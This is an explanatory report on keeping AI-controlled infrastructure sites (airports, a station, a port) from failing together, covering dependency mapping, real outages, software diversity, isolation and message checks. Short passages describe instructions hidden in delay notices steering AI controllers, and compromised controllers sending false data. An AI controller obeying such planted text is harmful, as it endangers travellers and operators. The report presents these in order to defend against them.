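Most of these experiments used office work, coding or general questions, so their results may understate or overstate the risk for physical infrastructure. Reid and colleagues note that software suits agents unusually well because a program can check the output and errors appear quickly. Long-range planning has no such check, and early errors affect every later step. However, an airport has physical evidence that text-based agents lack. A controller may accept a false message that a stand is free, but a camera can show the aircraft parked on it. Controllers that compare messages with their own sensor readings might stop errors much more often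 than the agents in these experiments did.

Site controllers may also use other kinds of AI. A planner trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated port may not read text, so it could not obey an instruction hidden in a notice. But it could still share blind spots with another planner trained in the same simulator and get into a cycle with other controllers.

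## Which sites would fail together, and how are fault domains drawn?

Operators can find many shared dependencies in advance by listing what each site needs and asking what would stop working without each item. The two large outages described below happened, but the detailed accounts come from the companies responsible. The probabilities are calculated from invented figures. The experiments on software diversity used small programs, so applying their results to site controllers is an inference.

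### Mapping what the sites share

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything each controller needs, including power, data, software, logins and staff.
2. Mark every item that two or more sites use.
3. Suppose that each marked item fails, and then that an attacker controls it.
4. Record which sites stop, and how soon.
5. Divide the item or give some sites a substitute, then repeat from step 3.

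For the first step, *The CLAIR Model* (Perry, 2026) offers a checklist of ten levels, from public utilities through equipment and office software to cloud services and safety systems. Perry recommends recording what a system needs from outside and what others need from it, and giving each link a weight. The framework is a proposal that Perry illustrates but does not test.

The table shows the procedure applied to the invented region of airports A and B, station S and port P. An identity service checks who is logging in and what they may do. An update channel is the route a supplier uses to send new software. A cloud region is a group of data centres, all in one area, whose computers a company rents out.

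| Shared dependency | Sites that use it | If it fails | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from one substation | A, S | Both stop when their backup power runs out | The attacker can cut power at the busiest hour |
| Identity service | A, B, S, P | Nobody can log in, but running controllers continue for a while | The attacker can log in at all four sites |
| Clock | A, B, S, P | The sites' clocks slowly drift apart | A false time makes valid messages look old, so sites reject them |
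| Model supplier | A, S, P | Three sites get no new plans | Three sites may get harmful plans |
| Update channel | A, P | Nothing stops at first | Harmful software runs at both sites |
| Cloud region | B, P | Both controllers stop, and so does the identity service | The attacker can alter data at B and P, and perhaps logins everywhere |

The last two columns often differ. For example, losing the update channel stops nothing at first, but an attacker who controls it can stop both A and P. An operator therefore needs separate maps of fault domains for faults and for compromises.

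Losing the cloud region would affect logins at all four sites, because the identity service runs there. If each site kept its own copy of the login records, the region's fault domain would shrink to B and P, but a site cut off from the identity service would keep accepting a password that the service had since cancelled.

A map like this can miss dependencies that suppliers do not disclose, as well as shared settings. Perry describes a voltage fluctuation in Northern Virginia that made 60 data centres disconnect from the grid at once, leaving it with a 1,500-megawatt surplus. The data centres may have had different owners and suppliers, but their protection systems evidently responded to the disturbance in the same way. The map should therefore also list the limits at which each site closes or disconnects.

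Operators also have to decide which dependency to deal with first. *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) describes a way to score risk as it spreads from one component to the next. The score depends on the strength of each link, the resilience of the components at either end, and the importance of the receiving component. For a company with 21 components and 33 dependencies, making components more resilient reduced the calculated risk about twice as much as an equivalent change in link strength or importance. This result comes from the scoring formula rather than from observed failures, and one of the three authors works for the company.

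### Zones, conduits and cells

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a site into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. The operator decides what level of protection each zone and conduit needs, from level 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

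At port P, for example, the crane controls could form one zone, the AI planner another and the office computers a third. All commands from the planner to the cranes would pass through one conduit, where the port could block any command not on an approved list. Software rules or hardware in the conduit can enforce this limit.

Zones do not show how far a failure will spread. Faraji and colleagues point out that the standard has no formula for how risk travels through conduits. Two zones can also be well protected from each other and still depend on the same clock or power supply. A zone boundary mainly defends against compromise, so the operator still has to check whether it also marks the edge of a fault domain.

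Cloud companies use cells to limit how many customers one failure can affect. Each cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own computers and data, and serves a fixed group of customers. If one planner serves 12 sites, its failure stops all 12, but if four cells serve three sites each, a failure in one cell stops only three.

Cells don't necessarily reduce total disruption. If the single planner fails once a year, it causes 12 site stoppages a year. If each of the four copies also fails once a year, stopping three sites each time, the total is still 4 × 3 = 12. But when one cell fails on its own, the other nine sites keep working and may be able to take some of the traffic.

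Airports A and B should be in different cells, because B can take some of A's flights only if B is still running. Stations and ports that can replace each other should also be in different cells.

A fault in something the cells share can still stop all 12 sites together. The four cells may run the same defective version of the planner or use the same identity service. The component that directs each site to its cell is shared too, so it should be as simple as possible.

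### How much does a common cause add?

The beta-factor model is a simple way for reliability engineers to include common causes in their calculations. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each site's failures comes from a cause that stops every site, and that the rest are independent. If each site fails with probability p on a given day, the probability that three sites all fail is approximately:

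βp + [(1 − β)p]³

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. If all failures are independent, β is 0 and the result is 1 in a billion. If 5% of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, and the second is less than 1 in a billion. All three sites would then fail together about once in 55 years, instead of once in 2.7 million years.

Almost all of the risk now comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth site would hardly change the result. If sites failed independently, a fourth would reduce the probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion. To lower the probability to 1 in 10 million without making the individual sites more reliable, the operator would have to reduce β from 5% to about 0.01%.

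In the model, every common cause stops every site. This is crude, because the substation in the invented region affects only A and S. An engineer could use a separate β for each shared dependency, but would then have more numbers to estimate.

Even one β is hard to measure. If a joint failure happens once in 55 years on average, an operator can learn little about its probability from a few years without one. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. An operator that claims a 1-in-a-billion risk is therefore probably relying on an untested assumption of independence.

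### A faulty update: CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Railway Technology reported that airports, airlines, train operators and ports were among those affected. Some airports and airlines continued with basic systems or pen and paper, while others said they could not operate flights.

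CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company sends out new versions of the sensor and, separately, small files of rules that describe suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a sensor version released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values.

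The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field. One of two new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in its memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the rule with a validation program, but the program missed the mistake because it was also written for 21 values.

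According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

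### What staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group, watches for trouble and then sends it to larger groups. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor this way, starting with its own computers and then early adopters before general release. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither protection covered the rule files. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages too, with a waiting period after each one, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

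If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, it would probably have noticed the problem in that time, because each computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of activity. About 85,000 computers would then have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

However, staged release had already missed part of the problem. The sensor version with the mismatch went through the normal release process in February and ran for almost five months before a rule used the 21st field. A waiting period reveals a defect only if something triggers it during that time. The British air traffic failure of September 2026 depended on a message arriving within one particular millisecond, so the defect behind it would probably have passed any reasonable waiting period.

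The stages should cover everything that can change how a site controller behaves, including new AI models, standing instructions, maps and safety limits as well as program code. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could replace it at every site at once, so operators would need the right to keep a fixed version.

In the invented region, A and P use the same update channel. The supplier could test an update in a simulator, install it at P, and wait through at least one busy period before installing it at A. Each site should also be able to return to the previous version without the supplier's help, because a crashed controller may be unable to download a fix.

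When an update repairs a security flaw, releasing it in stages leaves the later sites exposed until they receive it. The supplier can shorten the stages for an urgent repair, but then has less time to notice a defect. During the release, sites also run different versions, which must still be able to process one another's messages.

### A shared cloud region: Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its cloud into regions, each with several separate groups of data centres called availability zones. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in the Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that updated the database's network addresses.

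One program drew up a single plan of addresses for the whole region. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the plan into effect. They ran independently in three availability zones so that the loss of one zone would not stop the work. The failure happened in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
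3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. The three copies protected AWS against losing one zone, but they all changed the same record, so two working copies were able to interfere with each other and cause the failure.

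Engineers restored the addresses by 02:25, but customers still could not start new servers, although servers that were already running had continued to work. The system that managed the servers now had so much work waiting that its tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, and new servers started normally again at 13:50.

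Another system made matters worse by checking new servers before their network settings had arrived. It sometimes marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until AWS engineers switched off the automatic removal. The relays in Spain similarly disconnected equipment that the grid needed.

The regional boundary held in part. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could use those copies. But some customers could not sign in to the AWS management console in other regions because their logins depended on Northern Virginia. For the same reason, some users of Redshift, another Amazon database, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. Users whose login details were stored locally were unaffected.

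The regions also shared software, like cells with separate computers and identical code. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the defect, which suggests that other regions were running the same faulty program. The precise timing that triggered the defect occurred in only one region.

A site controller already running on a rented server in Northern Virginia might have continued through the outage if it did not need the database. If it had crashed and needed a new server, it could have stayed down until the afternoon. A dependency map should therefore record what a controller needs to restart as well as what it needs to keep running.

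### Would different software at each site help?

The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation with a mixture of systems kept some of its computers running. Using different planners at different sites might protect a region in the same way. The benefit depends on how often the planners fail in the same situation.

Engineers first studied this question for N-version programming, in which several programs written from one specification run side by side and vote on the answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals showed a threat that called for an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Every program passed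 200 preliminary tests and then ran on the same million inputs.

The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, a shortcut that can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds numbers.

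Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed a rigorous development method, and that the programs were small and poorly tested. They also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, that found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles study did not test for independence. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion as theirs using 20 other programs.

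The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it. Knight and Leveson did not claim that different versions are useless. Groups of three failed on about 0.004% of inputs, far less often than the average single program, but much more often than if failures were independent, when their results imply a rate closer to 0.0001%.

Programs written by AI have the same weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting by three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests.

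Changing the programming language apparently made little difference. Of the 429 inputs on which several programs failed, The Shape of Code counts 426 that caused joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Nearly all of the inputs therefore made several programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame.

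Using different AI models to write programs reduces shared failures more than writing the programs in different languages. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Having five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The shortfall from full independence fits the earlier finding that different language models often make the same mistakes.

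These experiments do not apply directly to a region, because the programs received the same input and could outvote a wrong answer. The planners at A and P handle different situations and cannot correct each other by voting. Using different planners there would not make either site more reliable, but it could make the two less likely to stop at the same time. It would help against a defective update or an attack on one supplier, but much less against a wrong safety rule that both planners follow.

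Two different programs at one site can also check each other without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their outputs differ. This catches many errors that affect only one program, but it also stops trains. A station could use the same method for decisions where stopping is safe, but an airport cannot stop an aircraft that is about to land.

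Diversity is also expensive. Writing N versions of a program traditionally cost about N times as much as writing one. AI has made this cheaper, but operators must still test, update and secure every version. They also need staff who understand each one, and an engineer from A may be unable to help at P during an emergency. More suppliers also give attackers more possible ways into the region. Knight and Leveson note that few people had compared diversity with spending the same money on better testing or formal proofs of correctness.

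A region that can afford only two planners would probably gain most by using different ones at A and B, because B can take A's flights only if B keeps running. The two planners should come from different suppliers and use different AI models. A separate team should write each planner's safety rules, and somebody should compare the two sets for shared mistakes.

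## How can a site be cut off from the others and keep running?

A site can run alone only if it has its own copy of everything its essential work needs, and staff who have practised working that way. The most detailed public advice on arranging this is *CI Fortify* (CI stands for critical infrastructure). Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published it in July 2026 with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The advice rests on the agencies' expert judgement and includes no measurements of how well sites have worked when isolated. Its main example is an invented electricity company, so applying it to an airport run by AI is an inference.

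The agencies were thinking mainly of attackers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the American agency CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their operational technology (OT). It wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". An earlier document from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) set a target of three months.

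### The six steps

The guidance has six steps, which airport A in the invented region could follow like this:

1. List the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that the essential service needs. A needs its stand planner and runway lights but not its car park website.
2. Identify the most important customers and set a minimum service for them. A might plan for 12 arrivals an hour instead of 40, with medical flights first.
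3. Group computers and networks by how critical they are and how exposed to attack, much like the zones described earlier.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems. For each one, A records the owner, the data it carries, how long A can manage without it and whom to phone if it fails.
5. Build points where staff can disconnect the vital systems, and remove any dependency that would stop those systems from working afterwards.
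6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The minimum service in step 2 determines how many people A needs. If one person takes ten minutes to arrange each flight by telephone, 12 flights an hour keep two people busy all the time. Covering both positions day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each. Isolating A protects airport B's computers but sends B more traffic, because the other 28 arrivals have to go elsewhere. B has room for only five of them.

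In step 4, operators can easily overlook a supplier's emergency remote access, a "private" cloud service or a mobile or satellite link. For step 6, the Australian agency recommends disconnecting all the vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may miss something they depend on. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the plan.

### Physical separation and isolation

A physically separate network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. Isolating a network means disconnecting it from other networks while it continues to operate.

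Suppose airport A has its own cables and switches for its gates and stands, but its planner needs a new flight list from the airlines every hour. A has physical separation, but it cannot run in isolation because the planner stops soon after staff unplug the link that carries the list.

At Station S, the train controls and office email use the same switches, and only software settings keep them apart. Staff can block all outside traffic and keep the trains running, but an attacker who controls a switch could remove the block. The agencies therefore treat physical separation as a requirement for physical isolation, the strongest form of isolation.

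The guidance advises against letting staff control backup generators from the office network, because an attacker there could then shut down controls that share no network equipment with the offices. The web version from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that operators should also manage cooling and physical security from their most critical networks.

The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States, shows what can happen when a company is not confident it can run its equipment without its office systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a breach of office IT led the company to shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution. Fuel shortages on the east coast lasted a week.

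### Shared services that defeat a disconnection

Even after staff have found every obvious link, a site may still depend on services from its offices or another organisation. The services in this table come from the guidance, but the effects on A are inferences.

| Shared service | What could happen at A without it |
|---|---|
| Identity | Staff cannot log in to the stand planner |
| Name lookup, which turns a computer's name into a network address | The planner cannot find the gate controls, although the cable to them is intact |
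| Clocks | Systems drift apart, and valid messages start to look old |
| Storage | The planner loses its maps and saved schedules |
| Virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several | The controls stop because the physical computer is in the office network |
| Certificates, which prove that a machine is genuine | Certificates expire and machines refuse to connect to one another |
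| Backups and configuration files | Staff cannot restore a broken controller |

Some of these failures would appear within minutes and others only after weeks. A clock that gains one second a day would be 90 seconds fast after three months, and a certificate valid for 60 days would have expired. A one-day test would miss both, so engineers should also check expiry dates and clock settings.

The remedy is to run a local copy of each service inside the OT network. Locally stored login details protected some users in a similar way during Amazon's outage. Sites can also depend on the same people and supplies. In a crisis, many operators would want the same engineers, incident responders and fuel at once, so the agencies advise checking in advance which contracts promise priority.

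### What each barrier stops

Operators can put several kinds of barrier between a site and its peers. The table combines the Australian guidance with *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners published in January 2026.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network (VLAN) | Ordinary traffic between groups of computers that use the same equipment | Anything, if a mistake or an attacker changes the settings |
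| Firewall | Traffic that its rules forbid | False data from an approved sender |
| Encrypted link | Attempts to read or alter data on the way | Anything the other end sends, including malware |
| One-way data diode | All data in one direction | Anything in the other direction |
| Cross-domain gateway | Data that does not match its rules | False data in the right format, and sometimes hidden data |
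| Unplugged cable | All data on that cable | Wi-Fi, forgotten cables and infected USB sticks |

**Virtual networks** are popular because almost all network equipment supports them. The Australian agency calls this type of control "minimally effective" and accepts it only as an interim measure until an operator has physical separation or strong encryption. The barrier is only a setting on equipment that both sides share. An attacker who takes over the equipment can change the setting, and if the equipment breaks, both sides lose the use of it. The agency has similar reservations about software that configures a whole network automatically.

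The simplest **firewall** rules check only the source, destination and type of traffic. More advanced firewalls also inspect the contents and can, for example, let a peer read a sensor but not change its settings. To do this with encrypted traffic, a firewall has to decrypt it first, so an attacker who breaks into the firewall may be able to read or alter everything that passes through.

**Data diodes** are hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, so nobody can reverse one by changing a setting. If A had an outgoing diode, it could keep sending passenger figures to S while receiving nothing back. This would protect A but not S, because a compromised controller at A could still send false figures. An incoming diode would keep A's data from leaking out but would still let in a delay notice with a malicious instruction hidden in it.

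Many programs also expect a reply confirming that their data arrived. A diode blocks that reply, and the Australian agency warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations this way. A second diode in the other direction would restore the replies, but the NCSC considers this bad design if ordinary software on the protected side then has to process untrusted data.

**Cross-domain gateways** combine several controls, sometimes including diodes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking all data except what fits predefined rules. A gateway at A could accept a flight number, a time and a stand but reject free text, which would keep out an instruction written into a delay notice. It could not check whether the time was correct. The agency also warns that administrators can misconfigure a gateway, and that complex files can contain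 data that it fails to detect.

### A five-stage plan for airport A

Disconnecting everything at once is disruptive, so the guidance includes a five-stage plan for its invented electricity company. The table adapts it to A.

| Stage | What A disconnects | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access from outside the airport | Suppliers' engineers and off-site supervisors cannot reach the controls |
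| 2 | Remote access from offices at the airport | Staff have to go to the control room to change anything |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks, including the internet and cloud | The controller loses any cloud-hosted model, outside forecasts and updates, and staff enter airline data by hand |
| 4 | Less important links to peers | S gets no automatic passenger forecasts, and A cannot see B's free stands |
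| 5 | All remaining links, including the one to the air traffic service | Staff arrange flights by telephone, and A drops to its minimum service |

Operators should define in advance what triggers each stage. An AI controller complicates stage 1 because it would keep its full authority after its off-site supervisors lost access. A should first bring those supervisors to the airport or limit the controller to giving advice.

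Stage 5 could be dangerous if staff suddenly lost flight data they needed to keep aircraft apart. The NCSC accepts that some data may have to keep flowing when losing it would be unsafe, and suggests protecting those links with controls such as diodes. A could keep receiving flight data through a diode that only lets data in, as long as it checked the values for anything unusual.

A site with good internal barriers may not need to go through every stage. If attackers compromise one supplier, for example, A could block only that supplier and keep its other connections. The NCSC warns that a site with few internal barriers may have to cut off everything. It also advises organisations with several sites to prepare a joint plan, in case attackers compromise something that all the sites use. In the invented region, that plan would have to allow for staff at all four sites trying to phone one another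 at once.

After disconnecting a site, staff have to make sure it stays disconnected. The Australian agency recommends inspecting the routes that network equipment uses and regularly trying to send data across the gap. If any gets through, somebody may have plugged a cable back in, or staff may have missed a link.

### What an AI controller needs on site

Ordinary control equipment can often run for years on the same program, but an AI controller may need something from outside the site every few minutes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several other countries, warns that some equipment now contains AI that may need an internet connection. It also advises operators to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

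A's controller stops planning at stage 3 if it sends its planning problems to a model in a distant data centre. A could keep a smaller model at the airport, though it might plan less well. A would also need its own weather instruments and saved timetables, which would become less accurate as airlines changed their flights.

The local model may also perform worst when A is cut off and most dependent on it. CISA notes that models can become less accurate when their inputs differ from their training data. An airport handling 12 flights an hour with several feeds missing would produce data very unlike the busy-airport data on which the model was probably trained. A should therefore test the model under those conditions beforehand. The software should also mark each disconnected feed as missing, so that the model does not fill in a plausible value.

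To keep running alone, A therefore needs on site:

- the model and planner, with enough computers, power and cooling to run them
- sensors, saved timetables and a simple way to make forecasts from them
- local copies of the shared services listed above
- offline copies of tested software, models and settings, with spare equipment on which to restore them
- supervisors who can switch the AI off, and staff who can run the minimum service without it

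The last item matters most if A's controller is compromised, because isolation would then protect B, S and P but leave that controller running A. CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. A's fire alarms and runway lights should therefore work without the model.

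Staff need to practice manual control. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. An airport that plans to handle 12 flights an hour without the AI should occasionally switch it off and run at that rate, perhaps on a quiet night.

An attacker may also have left malware inside the site before it was disconnected. The Australian agency therefore asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely from tested offline backups. Maersk had an offline copy in 2017 only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected it.

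### Costs and limits

According to the guidance, isolation has three main drawbacks. An isolated site misses security patches, so it becomes easier to attack when it reconnects. Outside security teams see less of what happens there, although an outgoing diode could still send them records. Staff also have to carry data in on USB sticks or other removable media, which may be infected. The machines that check these media for malware may also be missing updates.

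Full physical isolation may also be impossible for an operator whose sites are far apart or whose service depends on the internet. An operator that owns the cables between its sites can reserve some of the fibres, or some wavelengths of light within a fibre, for its vital systems. An operator that rents its connections should treat the telecommunications company's network as hostile and encrypt its data with a dedicated device. Encryption cannot keep the connection working, so it would not have helped the German railway in 2022, when somebody cut both sets of radio cables.

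If a vital system has to stay online, the agencies recommend a stronger boundary, possibly with a cross-domain gateway, and the ability to rebuild the system quickly.

In the invented region, port P would probably be the easiest site to isolate, because its cranes and yard are in one place and it can store containers for a while. Station S would be the hardest, because its trains depend on signals and radio far beyond the station. Real operators may soon learn more about their own limits, because CISA has begun pilot assessments of how well American infrastructure operators can run in isolation, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

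## How can sites exchange data without passing on faults?

A site that stays connected to its peers has to check each message before acting on it, and it needs a way to keep working when it cannot process one. The British air traffic failure of August 2023, which investigators have documented in detail, shows what happens when a system has no way to keep working. The rule on agreement described below is mathematically proven, but the worked examples use invented figures, and the newest designs have been tried only on computer tasks. Applying any of this to site controllers is an inference.

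### One flight plan stops two systems

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, NATS's flight planning system received a plan from Eurocontrol for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan followed the international rules. The planning system had to find the British part of the route and pass it to the NAS, the system that failed in 2026.

The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how one flight plan made the software shut down. The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The resulting route left British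 airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down to protect air traffic controllers from it.

The backup took over, received the same plan and shut itself off too. All this took about 20 seconds.

The main and backup systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have protected NATS against a fire or a broken computer. But they ran the same software, so any input that stopped one would stop the other. The design also passed the backup the same plan that had just stopped the main system, which made this common-cause failure almost certain. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

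The faulty plan then kept blocking the repair. The message delivery system kept each message in its queue until the planning system confirmed that the message had been processed. The planning system never confirmed the faulty plan, so each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan was delivered again and caused another shutdown. Engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new messages, but they did not know that the faulty plan was outside it. According to NATS, the log recorded an error but did not identify the plan. Staff contacted the supplier after about four hours, and its engineers found the solution within roughly 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

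During the failure, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75–100 million, but the review found no resulting safety incidents.

The review panel concluded that the system should have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the others. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and the supplier said that losing a plan could corrupt later updates to the same flight. Both objections are reasonable, but a design could meet them by setting aside the plan and any later updates to that flight, showing them to staff, and shutting down only if several plans failed within a few minutes.

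Evidence that appeared after the panel finished its report supports its findings. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the faulty plan to staff and kept running. The supplier left out the check that did this when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known the check existed.

The old version would therefore have been a better backup that morning than a second copy of the new one, although it lacked the rewrite's changes for Scottish airspace. NATS already uses different software in its main and backup systems for radio and radar, but it told the panel that the cost of developing and approving a second version was the main obstacle to doing this elsewhere. The panel asked NATS to review this policy, and the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists that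 recommendation as complete.

### What a message has to pass

The faulty flight plan came from a genuine sender in the correct format, so checking only the sender and format would not have stopped it. In the invented region, station S could apply more checks to the passenger forecasts it receives from airport A. Suppose the true figure for the next hour is 3,000, the same as the previous hour's, but A's controller sends a false one.

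| Check at S | False figure of 30,000 | False figure of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Did A send it? | Passes | Passes |
| Does it fit the fixed fields? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it between 0 and 5,000? | Rejected | Passes |
| Is it within 2,000 of the last hour's figure? | Rejected | Passes |
| Is it less than ten minutes old? | Passes | Passes |
| Does it match an independent count? | Rejected | Rejected |
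| How far may it change the plan? | Has no effect if rejected earlier | Adds one train at most |

A site proves that it sent a message by attaching a digital signature, a code that only that site can produce and that no longer matches if somebody alters the message on the way. Signatures keep out impostors, but they don't protect against a worn sensor at the sending site or an attacker who has control of that site's controller and can sign any message.

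Fixed fields keep out instructions hidden in free text. They should also state the unit, which would have prevented the mix-up over wind speed in the earlier example. Another field should show whether A measured or estimated the figure, and allow "unknown" so that A doesn't have to guess.

The range limit is based on what is physically possible. About 75 passengers from each flight go to S, so 30,000 in an hour would require 400 arrivals at an airport that handles 40. The limit on change catches smaller jumps, but an attacker can stay below it by raising the figure a little every hour. It can also reject a correct figure when S most needs accurate data. For example, if A reopens after a closure, the number of passengers may rise from zero to 3,000 in an hour. S should therefore refer a sudden change to staff instead of discarding it.

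An expiry time stops the receiving site from acting on a forecast for an hour that has already passed, but it works only if the site's clock is accurate. Messages should also be numbered so that the site can avoid replacing a newer one with an older one. The site has to compare the numbers at the moment it changes the plan, because an earlier check may be out of date by then. One of Amazon's databases failed in 2025 after a slow program relied on a check it had made earlier.

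The false 4,500 passes all of these checks. To catch it, S needs information that A does not control. The air traffic service could tell S that 40 flights are due, which suggests 3,000 passengers. S could also count people in the walkway from the airport. If 750 pass in the first 15 minutes, the hourly figure is probably 3,000, since 4,500 would mean about 1,125. The flight list gives an earlier warning, but the walkway count is more direct. Neither helps if it comes from A's database, because it would then contain the same error as the 4,500.

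The cap limits the damage when no independent count is available. If each train carries 500 people, S needs six trains for 3,000 passengers and nine for 4,500. Suppose the cap lets A's messages add only one train an hour unless staff approve more. S then reserves seven trains, and port P loses one slot for its container trains instead of three. The cap must cover all of A's messages together, or an attacker could send three messages and get three extra trains. But if 4,500 people really are coming, seven trains leave 1,000 of them on the platform until staff approve more.

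When a message fails a check, S should reject it, tell A and the staff which message it was, and use its own estimate from the timetable. S should still consider A's later messages, because one bad forecast is weak evidence that the next will be bad, and blocking a peer over one message would repeat the mistake of 2023.

### Software circuit breakers and repeated requests

A peer can also fail by answering slowly or not at all. A software circuit breaker handles this by stopping calls to the failing system and later testing whether it has recovered. It has three states, named after an electrical switch, which lets current through when it is closed:

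- In the closed state, requests go through as normal and the breaker counts the failures.
- After a set number of failures, such as five in a minute, it moves to the open state. Requests to the peer stop, and the controller uses a substitute at once instead of waiting.
- After a pause, perhaps 30 seconds, it moves to the half-open state and lets one test request through. If the peer answers, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again.

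Circuit breakers matter because most programs repeat a request that gets no answer. This is sensible after a brief glitch but harmful when a peer is overloaded. Suppose A can answer 100 requests a second, and B, S and P each send it 20. If A stops for a minute and each controller repeats every unanswered request three times, the load rises from 60 requests a second to 240, more than twice what A can answer.

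When A restarts, it receives 240 requests a second but can answer only 100, so its queue grows by 140 every second. If A works through the queue in order, its answers soon arrive after the other controllers have stopped waiting, so they treat the requests as failed and send them again. A is then working at full speed, but the other controllers use none of its answers. This can continue indefinitely, even though A could easily handle the original 60 requests a second. Amazon's engineers had to clear a similar backlog in 2025.

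With circuit breakers, B, S and P would send A three test requests instead of 240 a second. They should also wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, and add a small random delay so they don't all retry at once. Once the tests succeed, they should increase their requests gradually.

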